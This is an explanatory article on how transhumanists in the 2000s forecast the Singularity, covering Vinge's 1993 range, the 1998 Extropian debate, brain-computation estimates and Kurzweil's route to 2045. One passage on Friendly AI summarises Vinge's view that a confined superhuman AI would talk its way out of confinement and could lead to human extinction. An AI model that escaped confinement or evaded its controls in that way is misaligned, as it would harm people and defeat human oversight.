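# Early predictions of friendly AI and the 2045 Singularity among transhumanists in the 2000s

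## What transhumanists meant by the Singularity and Friendly AI

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend their abilities and lifespan beyond natural human limits. In the years around 2004, many transhumanists expected machines to surpass human intelligence within a few decades, an event they called the Singularity. They argued on mailing lists, on websites and at conferences about when it would happen and whether humanity would survive it. People now most often date the Singularity to 2045, but that date comes from a book the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in September 2005, so transhumanists in 2004 did not necessarily share it.

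Much of the early discussion took place on the email list of the Extropians, a 1990s transhumanist movement around the philosopher Max More and his Extropy Institute. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 as a broader organization. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which drew Singularitarians, people who thought the Singularity likely and worked to bring it about safely. Kurzweil's readers were a looser group with no organization to join. These circles overlapped considerably. More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all wrote comments for the same 1998 debate about the Singularity, which then moved to the Extropians' list.

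### One word for several events

The idea of the Singularity is older than its name. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting machines to take control at some stage, and credits the statistician I. J. Good with describing the mechanism in 1959. Good's best-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a deadline that had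 already passed when transhumanists were making their own forecasts in 2004.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, popularized the name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He borrowed a term for the place where a mathematical model breaks down. He argued that our models of the future stop working once minds greater than ours drive progress, and he reported that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully already felt an opaque wall ahead of them. He did not claim to have used the word first, and quotes a recollection of John von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity", though von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technological progress in mind. Kurzweil later used the word differently, for a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that human life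 is irreversibly different.

In a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted these usages into three schools. The accelerating-change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that smarter minds will make the future far stranger than we expect. The intelligence-explosion school, in which Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. These mild claims support one another, but their strong forms conflict. In the strong form of accelerating change, technology follows smooth exponential curves, so a forecaster can read arrival dates off them. But if nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, as the strong event-horizon claim holds, the curves are useless beyond the point where such minds appear. And if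 intelligence explodes, progress after that point will run much faster than the old curves. Of the three schools, only accelerating change offers a method for predicting a year.

Whether a prediction of "the Singularity in 2030" came true would depend on the definition. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory switches on a machine that outthinks every living person, but the machine then needs fifteen years to design a noticeably better successor. The prediction would be right if it meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, but wrong if it meant Good's intelligence explosion, because the machine took so long to improve on itself. Someone following Kurzweil's usage would have to look at hospitals, factories and households, and might well find daily life much as it was in 2029. An old Extropian FAQ, which Yudkowsky also mentions, defined the Singularity as the time when technological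 development is at its fastest and just about to slow down, so nobody could confirm the year until progress had visibly slowed.

### Vinge's forecast of 1993

The abstract of Vinge's 1993 essay predicts that within thirty years, or by 2023, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly after. Vinge was more careful in the body of the essay, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. To keep his prediction from sliding forward in the same way, Vinge gave fixed years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

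Vinge's 2005–2030 forecast for the Singularity covered four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that wake up with their users, interfaces so intimate that the human user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than pure AI. Citing the forecast as one about AI alone therefore narrows his claim.

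Vinge based his prediction mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware over several decades, on which the first three of his routes largely depend. He reported on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992, where most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. That means between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range, though he does not make this calculation himself. A minority at the workshop thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge conceded, we might never see a Singularity.

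Vinge's reasoning has a gap, which he partly acknowledged. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. That should put the date well after hardware parity, yet his range ends at about the same time as Moravec's range for parity. He also gave no probabilities, saying only that he would be surprised by a date outside his range. The range is best read as an informed judgement based on one trend. To his credit, he also described what failure would look like: hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work that the trend required.

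### What the Extropians disputed in 1998

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson tried to have Vinge's idea examined critically. Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, among them Good, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians' list. The participants spent most of their effort on questions other than Vinge's dates of 2005 and 2030.

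One question was whether anyone can know anything about a world run by superhuman minds. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney discussed the popular comparison that we will be to posthumans as insects are to us. He noted that insects do predict the human behaviour that matters to them. A butterfly avoids large animals, and this crude model of us works because people sometimes try to catch butterflies. So perhaps we too could foresee some simple features of posthuman behaviour. By then Vinge had partly retreated from his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In his replies to the commentators, he remarked that they mostly attacked this claim, whereas people usually doubted whether machines could equal humans at all. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he defended a milder one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable"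 than in the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, found little to object to in that wording and moved on to speed.

The disagreement was sharper over "timing", by which Hanson meant how fast things would change once superhuman minds existed. He read Vinge as claiming that rates of progress rise with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might have been too weak so far to matter, but that if their total power kept growing, it would overtake that of human brains within a few decades. Hanson replied that even this might only produce an economy that doubles every two years, and he was not sure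 that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Hanson thought the most coherent argument for explosive growth was one of Yudkowsky's, which started from human-equivalent computers in about 2035. Suppose that researchers working at human speed need two years to double the speed of computers. Once the researchers are themselves computers, each doubling also halves the time that the next one takes, so the waiting times add up as

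2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and after four years computing power is infinite. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of hardware, and that hiring twice as many chip designers next year would hardly halve it. His evidence is about adding researchers, though, while the series depends on researchers who each think faster, so it does not quite refute the argument. Yudkowsky did not defend the series as a forecast anyway. He called it an illustration of positive feedback and said that nothing justified extending the doublings forever. Vinge, for his part, denied that his singularity implied anything infinite.

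The participants also disagreed about what the Singularity was. Damien Sullivan argued that in one sense it had already happened, because corporations and markets achieve things beyond any single mind. Michael Lorrey thought it would never happen, because it recedes like a horizon as people grow more capable. Hanson had picked Vinge's version to keep the discussion focused, and he gave up when Vinge restated it. As far as Hanson could tell, Vinge's concept meant only that big changes will follow once superhumans exist, and Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his separate, dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, saw no point in dissecting one man's concept and wanted to discuss the event that would actually happen on Earth.

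Vinge ranked the possible outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet. As of 15 September 1998, he thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt rise to superhuman intelligence, from a finely distributed network of machines. The second most likely was that the Singularity would never happen, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. This ranking is a reason not to treat the range he gave in 1993 as a settled conviction.

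### Human-level AI, superintelligence, seed AI and Friendly AI

Forecasts about "AI" can refer to different kinds of machine. A human-level AI can do the intellectual work that a typical person can do. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a later paper, sets the standard at average human performance on ordinary tasks, including shopping for a costume and writing ironic limericks. A superintelligence far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Vinge distinguished superintelligence from mere speed, asking whether a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. Writers disagreed about how long the step from human level to superintelligence would take, so a date for one gives a date for the other only if the forecaster also says how long that step takes. Vinge thought it would be short, but noted that More found human-level AI fairly plausible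 and superintelligence much more remote.

Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for an AI built to improve its own design repeatedly until it surpasses its makers. The seed can start well below human level. This affects the predicted dates, because a programmer who believes in seed AI need not wait for computers to match the brain. In his 1998 posts, Yudkowsky said that having substantially less computing power than a brain would only make the job slower.

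Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a superhuman AI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity. This is difficult because the system will rewrite itself many times, and its goals have to survive every revision. Vinge's essay had already discussed two ways to control a superhuman AI. He thought confinement would fail because an AI that thought a million times faster than its jailers would eventually talk its way out. He also argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make the AI less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous designs. He counted human extinction among the possible results. In 1998, Yudkowsky was arguing that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge replied that he found the case appealing, but warned that successful ideologies have often made both claims, whether or not they were true. Yudkowsky turned to the safety problem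 only after founding the Singularity Institute. From then on, he needed somebody to work out how to make an AI friendly before anybody built a superhuman one, and a forecast of when superhuman AI would arrive could not establish whether that would happen.

### Why the year mattered

Many transhumanists hoped for radical life extension, and they expected superhuman intelligence to deliver the medicine for it or some more exotic way of preserving a person. A fifteen-year delay could therefore determine whether they died. Someone born in 1955 would be 75 in 2030, the last year of Vinge's range, and 90 in 2045. Many people reach 75 in reasonable health, but few live to 90.

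Transhumanists who feared the Singularity had a reason to hope for delay, because if an unfriendly superintelligence would kill everyone, each extra year gave more time to solve the safety problem. Vinge hoped for a slow transition because he thought it would be much safer. An ageing Extropian who also took Yudkowsky's later warnings seriously therefore had reasons to want the Singularity both sooner and later.

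## Estimating when computers would match the human brain

Vinge's forecast depended heavily on computers becoming as powerful as the brain, but he did not calculate when they would. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil did, in work published between 1997 and 2005. They estimated how many operations a human brain performs per second, then extrapolated past growth in the computing speed that a given sum of money could buy to find when it would reach that number.

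Suppose the money buys P operations per second in the starting year, the brain performs C, and the computing power that the money buys doubles every D years. Then

crossing year = starting year + D × log₂(C ÷ P)

where the logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. If C is a million times P, about twenty doublings remain. The crossing is then twenty years away if computing power doubles every year, and forty years away if it doubles every two.

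People had been reasoning like this for decades. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a catalogue from a project that studies AI forecasts, includes Good's 1970 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 1993, give or take a decade. He based it partly on the price of electronic components and the number of neurons in the brain. In 1978 Moravec expected brain-equivalent hardware to be cheap within ten years. In 1988 the computer scientist David Waltz predicted the hardware for 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years. By 2004 Moravec's first date had long passed and Good's range had just ended, which is a reason to look closely at how the brain's computing power was estimated.

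### Moravec's scaling from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began his estimate with a piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers already knew how to imitate. The paper appeared in the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, so its first readers were transhumanists.

The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

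1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec reckoned that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Moravec used chess to check the estimate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer while it played, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain the close match. This check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have been about as plausible. Moravec also compared memory. The brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), at one byte each,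 would hold 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, roughly the ratio computer designers had always used.

The weakest step is the scaling from retina to brain. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so the brain has only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count gives 10¹² instructions per second, a hundredth of what he got by scaling by volume. He had scaled by neurons himself in the 1980s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls extrapolating from a billion operations per second for the retina to 10 trillion (10¹³) for the brain, and predicting that a $10,000 computer would reach that level by about 2020 or 2030. *Brain limits*, an essay on the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle's website, also scales by neurons. Because counts of the brain's neurons ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹², its result ranges from 10¹² to 10¹⁴.

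Moravec's figure works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce the combined behavior of a group of a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

Moravec also had to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful. But AI researchers could afford only cheaper and cheaper machines, so their programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec considered barely the power of an insect. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country. If Moravec is right, AI's early failures are weak evidence of what it will do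 with enough hardware. Bostrom used the same argument, though many critics doubted that hardware was the main obstacle.

### Counting neurons and connections

Kurzweil estimated the brain's power by multiplying its parts. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, assumed that most of the brain's calculation happens in the connections between neurons:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps).

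He called this conservatively high. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", the appendix to his 2005 book, he used 10¹⁶ cps for a program that reproduces what each region of the brain does. He thought simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ cps.

Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, did a similar calculation with different inputs. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, with each synapse carrying 100 signals a second of about 5 bits each. This gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as an upper bound because the brain seems to have a lot of redundancy, since many neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower bound.

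Kurzweil and Bostrom agree about the number of neurons, yet Bostrom's estimate of the brain's computing power, before rounding, is about twelve times Kurzweil's. Part of the gap comes from a biological disagreement about how many synapses a neuron has and how often signals cross them. The rest arises because Bostrom counts 5 bits per signal, while Kurzweil counts one calculation. No measurement could settle this second difference, because someone has to choose how to convert nerve signals into computer instructions.

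The larger gap, between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷, depends on how much detail a program can leave out. Bostrom thought the retina was a reasonable guide. Detecting edges is a simple task that evolution has had a long time to optimize, so the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is probably at least as redundant as the retina and would allow at least as many shortcuts. But he also saw a difficulty with Moravec's figure, because engineers can replace a thousand neurons with a short program only if they know what those neurons do. If they have to build a whole artificial brain to find out, they will learn the shortcuts too late to use them in building the first one. Moravec's estimate therefore depends on progress in neuroscience as well as on measurements of the brain.

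### Where the lines cross

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 trillion operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 or 18 months, supercomputers would reach his lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and his upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get time on such machines.

Moravec thought supercomputers were the wrong basis for an estimate, because no one would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when there are millions of real ones. He instead estimated when a powerful enough computer would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997, so they needed about twenty more doublings to match the brain. That gives 2017 if computing power doubles every year and 2027 if it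 doubles every eighteen months.

Kurzweil also used $1,000, and his main forecast for one human brain was 2023. He fitted a curve to 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century and concluded that the doubling time itself was shrinking, from three years before 1950 to one year by 2001. His formula for S, the cps that $1,000 buys, is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The formula implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. If the pace had stayed at its 2000 level, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ cps in 2026 instead of 2023. Kurzweil's definition of a calculation has a larger effect. In the 2001 essay, his figures from 2000 onwards refer to the simple calculations of a neural network's connections, which he thought specialized chips could do at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. He estimated that this factor was equivalent to about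 six years of progress.

None of these dates is 2045, which Kurzweil reached by comparing computers with all human brains combined. The dates also don't all refer to intelligent machines. In *The Singularity*, an interview he gave at 53, Kurzweil expects the hardware in about twenty years. He stands by the range of 2020 to 2050, from his 1980s book, for machines that match human intelligence.

In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall (2006) estimates that matching the brain takes between 10 and 10,000 teraops (trillions of operations per second). The upper figure is Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ cps. The lower figure equals Moravec's estimate from the 1980s and is a tenth of his 1998 estimate. On Hall's curve, the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every year, from 0.001 teraops in 2000 to 1 in 2010, 1,000 in 2020 and 1,000,000 in 2030.

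If the brain needs 10 teraops, the crossing comes a little over three doublings after 2010, in about 2013. If it needs 10,000, the crossing comes in about 2023. So people who disagree a thousandfold about the brain end up only ten years apart. The dates move much more when the doubling time changes (the slower rows start from Hall's value for 2000):

| Computing power doubles every | $1,000 buys 10 teraops | $1,000 buys 10,000 teraops |
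|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2013 | 2023 |
| 18 months | 2020 | 2035 |
| 2 years | 2027 | 2047 |

Kurzweil often stressed that errors about the brain would delay his predicted dates only a little. In a discussion published as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil believed. Kurzweil answered that a factor of a thousand would add nine years, a factor of a million seventeen, and a factor of a billion twenty-six. His arithmetic is correct but assumes that his doubling time is right. Each extra year in the doubling time adds a year for every doubling still needed, so increasing it from one year to two delays the 10,000-teraops date by over 23 years.

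The estimates therefore depended heavily on whether the doubling would continue. "Moore's law", the usual name for the trend, was hard to extrapolate. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, had described how many transistors fit on a chip, and his doubling time went from one year in 1965 to two years in 1975. Bostrom preferred to restate the law as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. He trusted it for only about fifteen years, until 2012, so by his own standard it could not support his upper-bound dates of 2015 to 2024. Moravec was more confident. He recalled that engineers in the mid-1970s had given detailed reasons why chips could not shrink much further, and that the industry had then solved those problems and sped up. Kurzweil expected Moore's law itself to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits taking over. Past progress supported both Moravec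 and Kurzweil, but it did not guarantee that the next solution would come on time or keep the same pace.

The predicted date also depends on how much money the forecaster assumes will be spent on the computer. Changing that sum a thousandfold has the same effect as changing the estimate for the brain a thousandfold. Hall pointed out that a good decision-maker is worth at least a million dollars to a corporation. For a million dollars, his curve reaches 10 teraops in about 2003 and 10,000 in about 2013. On this basis, he claimed in 2006 that the hardware for AI with sophisticated algorithms already existed. Grace (2015) makes a related objection to Moravec's figure of $1,000. A machine that matched a human at that price could earn several hundred times what it cost, in which case companies would want to buy it long before it got that cheap. Later forecasters often project spending along with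 prices. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that models combining trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computation used for training now centre on the 2030s.

### What $1,000 has bought since

Home computers soon fell behind the yearly doubling. In 2009, in a passage that Grace quotes, Moravec put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS, up from 100 MIPS in 1997. That is a doubling roughly every 22 months. On Hall's curve, $1,000 would have bought about fifty times as much computing power by then. Moravec thought that costs had been falling more slowly since 1990, and he now allowed another 20 to 30 years for computers to match the human brain. This moved his date from the 2020s to between 2029 and 2039.

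Grace was not convinced of a slowdown. In April 2015, she found hardware prices in line with Moravec's earlier projection. But Moravec used MIPS, which count the general instructions a home computer's processor runs, while Grace priced FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, which count arithmetic. Chips that do many sums in parallel can deliver FLOPS far more cheaply than a general processor delivers instructions.

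In AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace gives the price of hardware by the hour so that readers can compare it with a wage. Treating Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ cps as 10¹⁶ FLOPS, she got a price of $1,000 an hour and expected it to fall to $100 in about four years. Across all the brain estimates she considered, the 2015 price ran from $3 to $1 trillion an hour, a range of more than eleven factors of ten. If prices fall tenfold every four years, that range corresponds to about 46 years, so Grace placed the point when the hardware's price would match a wage somewhere in a "half-century long haze".

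Graphics cards allow a more recent comparison, because they are about the cheapest way for an individual to buy parallel arithmetic. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 4090 in October 2022 at a list price of $1,599 and rated it at about 83 trillion single-precision (32-bit) floating-point operations per second. That is about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000, half of Moravec's figure for the brain and a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's. The card does several times as many operations at lower precision, which is often good enough for neural networks. That rate exceeds Moravec's 10¹⁴ per $1,000 but is still well short of Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. The card's 24 gigabytes of memory is about one four-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

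The card implies an average doubling time of about 17 months from Hall's 0.001 teraops in 2000. This slightly overstates the pace, since Hall's series presumably starts with an ordinary processor and a graphics card is not a complete computer. The pace has also been uneven. The card's successor, the RTX 5090 of January 2025, performs about 105 trillion single-precision operations per second for $1,999, almost exactly the same number per dollar. Moravec's forecast of the 2020s was therefore about right for raw arithmetic, if one accepts his low estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's forecast of 2023 was too early by his own estimate of the brain, which would take four to eight more doublings to reach, depending on the numerical precision used for the comparison.

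### Bostrom's postscripts

Supercomputers did better, and Bostrom followed them in dated postscripts to his paper. In October 1998 he reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a machine that would perform 10 trillion operations per second in 2000, slightly ahead of the trend if anything. In August 2000 he thought hardware was advancing somewhat faster than expected, because IBM was planning a computer, Blue Gene, that would pass 10¹⁵ operations per second by about 2005. Blue Gene would reach that speed by combining very many processors, each not dramatically faster than before, so he now wanted to track how much computing power a fixed sum such as $100 million buys.

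By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the speed record had doubled about every 13 months since December 1997. Blue Gene/L was slower than the machine Bostrom had expected, but it exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain. Bostrom's most testable prediction, made eight years earlier, therefore came true, since he had expected hardware to reach that level between 2004 and 2008.

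The same postscript made the brain estimates less certain. Work on the early stages of hearing had produced another figure of about 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain, which supported Moravec. But the Blue Brain project in Switzerland had begun to simulate a small column of cortex, 10,000 neurons in realistic detail, on a computer performing 22.8 trillion operations per second. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in that much detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹, a hundred times his old upper bound. The same scaling gives ten times that figure if the brain has 100 billion neurons, as his original estimate assumed. Reaching 2 × 10¹⁹ from the record computer speed of 2005 would take sixteen more doublings, or sixteen to twenty-four years at the rates he had used in 1997. He did not think a simulation necessarily had to be so detailed, and said that Blue Brain, if it worked,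 would provide hard evidence of an upper bound.

Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in 2005, and no major one in March 2008, when he added his last postscript. He explained there that he had deliberately written of "the case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century, and did not deny that there was a case against. All things considered, he thought superintelligence had less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

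## How Kurzweil calculated 2045

Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would be as powerful as one human brain in 2023. He arrived at 2045 by comparing the combined power of all the computers the world will make in a year with that of all human brains. The later date requires computing power to keep growing for two more decades after 2023, and faster than before. Kurzweil expected this growth because of a general theory of progress, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

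### The law of accelerating returns

As Kurzweil explained the law in 2001, an evolutionary process uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, so each stage is faster than the last. He applied this to life as well as technology. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, while Homo sapiens took only hundreds of thousands. People needed tens of thousands of years to master sharp edges, fire and the wheel, but by the year 1000 a major change took only a century or two. He estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade.

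The law also includes a second kind of feedback. When a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the growth rate itself increases. Kurzweil used this to explain the shrinking doubling time he found across 49 calculators and computers.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* derives this mathematically. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that

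V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Knowledge then grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. Next he adds N, the resources that people put into computing, which also grow exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV.

The proportional growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N. Because N keeps rising, each doubling takes less time than the last. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth.

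Kurzweil's mathematics is correct, but he gives no measurements to support its two assumptions: that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use. He calls the first assumption conservative, though, because innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. His main evidence that the doubling time will keep shrinking is that it shrank from three years to two and then to one during the twentieth century.

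In some similar equations, such as dW/dt = W², knowledge (W) becomes infinite after a finite time. Kurzweil considered such equations but rejected them because matter and energy are apparently finite and double exponential growth fitted his data. So he could not date the Singularity by finding when a curve reaches infinity, and he needed another way to choose a year.

Critics have also doubted that the law holds for technology in general. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, posted on the forum LessWrong, accuses him of cherry-picking his examples. Commenters there suggested examples he had left out, such as nuclear power, drug discovery, construction costs and transport. The fastest military and passenger aircraft, the Blackbird and Concorde, were by then about forty years old and already retired. These cases count against a law of all technology, but they do little to weaken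 the 2045 date, which Kurzweil calculated from computing alone. One commenter also listed processor clock speed, which had stalled, but another replied that Kurzweil relies on computing power per dollar, which had kept rising.

### From one brain to all of them

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from the book. It starts with the computing power of all living people. Kurzweil rounds the population up to ten billion and uses his figure of 10¹⁶ cps for one brain:

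10¹⁰ brains × 10¹⁶ cps = 10²⁶ cps.

He then estimates how much computing power the world will buy in a year. In 2005 it was spending more than $10¹¹ a year on computation, and he expected this to reach $10¹², or a trillion dollars, by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000. If $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, the world will add

10⁹ × 10¹⁷ cps = 10²⁶ cps

in a single year, as much as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps. The year's production would then be

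10⁹ × 10²⁶ cps = 10³⁵ cps,

a billion times the computing power of humanity.

In *Questions and Answers*, a text on the book's website, Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045 because he expects the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

The factor of a billion comes from the assumed spending of a trillion dollars, which is a billion times $1,000. Kurzweil's criterion is therefore met once $1,000 buys as much computing power as all of humanity has.

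### Why he separated 2029 from 2045

Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing with it in writing could not tell it from a person. He later bet publicly on this. He thought engineers would have the hardware and software to reproduce human intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

Kurzweil calls these human-level machines only the precursor of the Singularity. He expected machines to do most of civilization's thinking at some point in the 2030s, because human brains have a fixed capacity while machine intelligence doubles every year. Machines would also have access to their own designs and improve them in faster and faster cycles. The Singularity comes when progress is so fast that people without enhanced brains can no longer follow it.

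Kurzweil considered the early 2030s, when he expected each year's new computers to equal all human brains in computing capacity, but he decided that this would not expand our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why such an event would not be disruptive. On Kurzweil's assumptions, it would be like adding ten billion people to the workforce every year, and he thought machines would have further advantages because they are more accurate and can always run at peak capacity.

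Good and Yudkowsky would have considered 2029 the more important year. If human-level machines can redesign themselves, the intelligence explosion might begin then and be over long before 2045. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil described what a thousand scientists could do if they were a thousand times as intelligent as today's and thought a thousand times as fast. If machines like that took over computer design, hardware should improve far more quickly than it did under human engineers. But his formula for hardware prices, which he fitted to the work of human engineers, allows only for a gradual shortening of the doubling time, even after the machines arrive.

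Exponential growth also has no natural turning point. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable, but where an exponential curve seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the graph. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, it will rise smoothly to about 7 times the 2000 rate in 2029 and about 23 times in 2045.

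Kurzweil (2006) explained in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, that he was not predicting infinite growth. He compared the Singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, where density is still finite but an outside observer has difficulty seeing any further. The comparison does not explain why the horizon should be in 2045. Kurzweil had no measure of how much progress an unenhanced person can follow, so he could not calculate the date the way physicists calculate where a black hole's event horizon lies.

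The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to his book, also thinks that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if readers take it literally. Kurzweil wrote that the twentieth century achieved about twenty years of progress at the year-2000 rate, that the next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, and that the same amount again would take only seven. These figures make it easy to assume, wrongly, that the time keeps halving, which would mean infinite progress by 2028. Under Kurzweil's own rule, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 13, 7, 5 and 3 years, and total progress by any date is finite.

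### How fast computing has to grow

Computing power per $1,000 has to double thirty times in thirteen years, or about once every five months, to get from 10¹⁷ cps in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045. Kurzweil does not state this rate, but it follows from his figures. It is more than twice as fast as the yearly doubling he reported in 2005. He points out in *Questions and Answers* that yearly doubling takes thirty years to produce a billionfold increase. At that pace, the date would be 2062.

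His figure of 10¹⁷ may be unrepresentatively low, though. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, the world produces between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ cps a year in the early 2030s, and the upper figure implies that $1,000 buys 10²⁰ cps. *Questions and Answers* also gives a higher figure than 10¹⁷, with $1,000 buying a thousand brains, or 10¹⁹ cps, by 2030. Growing from 10²⁰ in 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes only twenty doublings, or one about every eight months. The formula in the book's appendix implies a similar doubling time of about ten months in 2032 and eight months in 2045.

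The 2045 date roughly fits Kurzweil's theory, but only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. The dates below assume that it stays constant from 2032. They are calculated from his figures and do not appear in his book.

| Computing power doubles every | Date if $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ cps in 2032 | Date if $1,000 buys 10²⁰ cps in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2062 | 2052 |
| 18 months | 2077 | 2062 |
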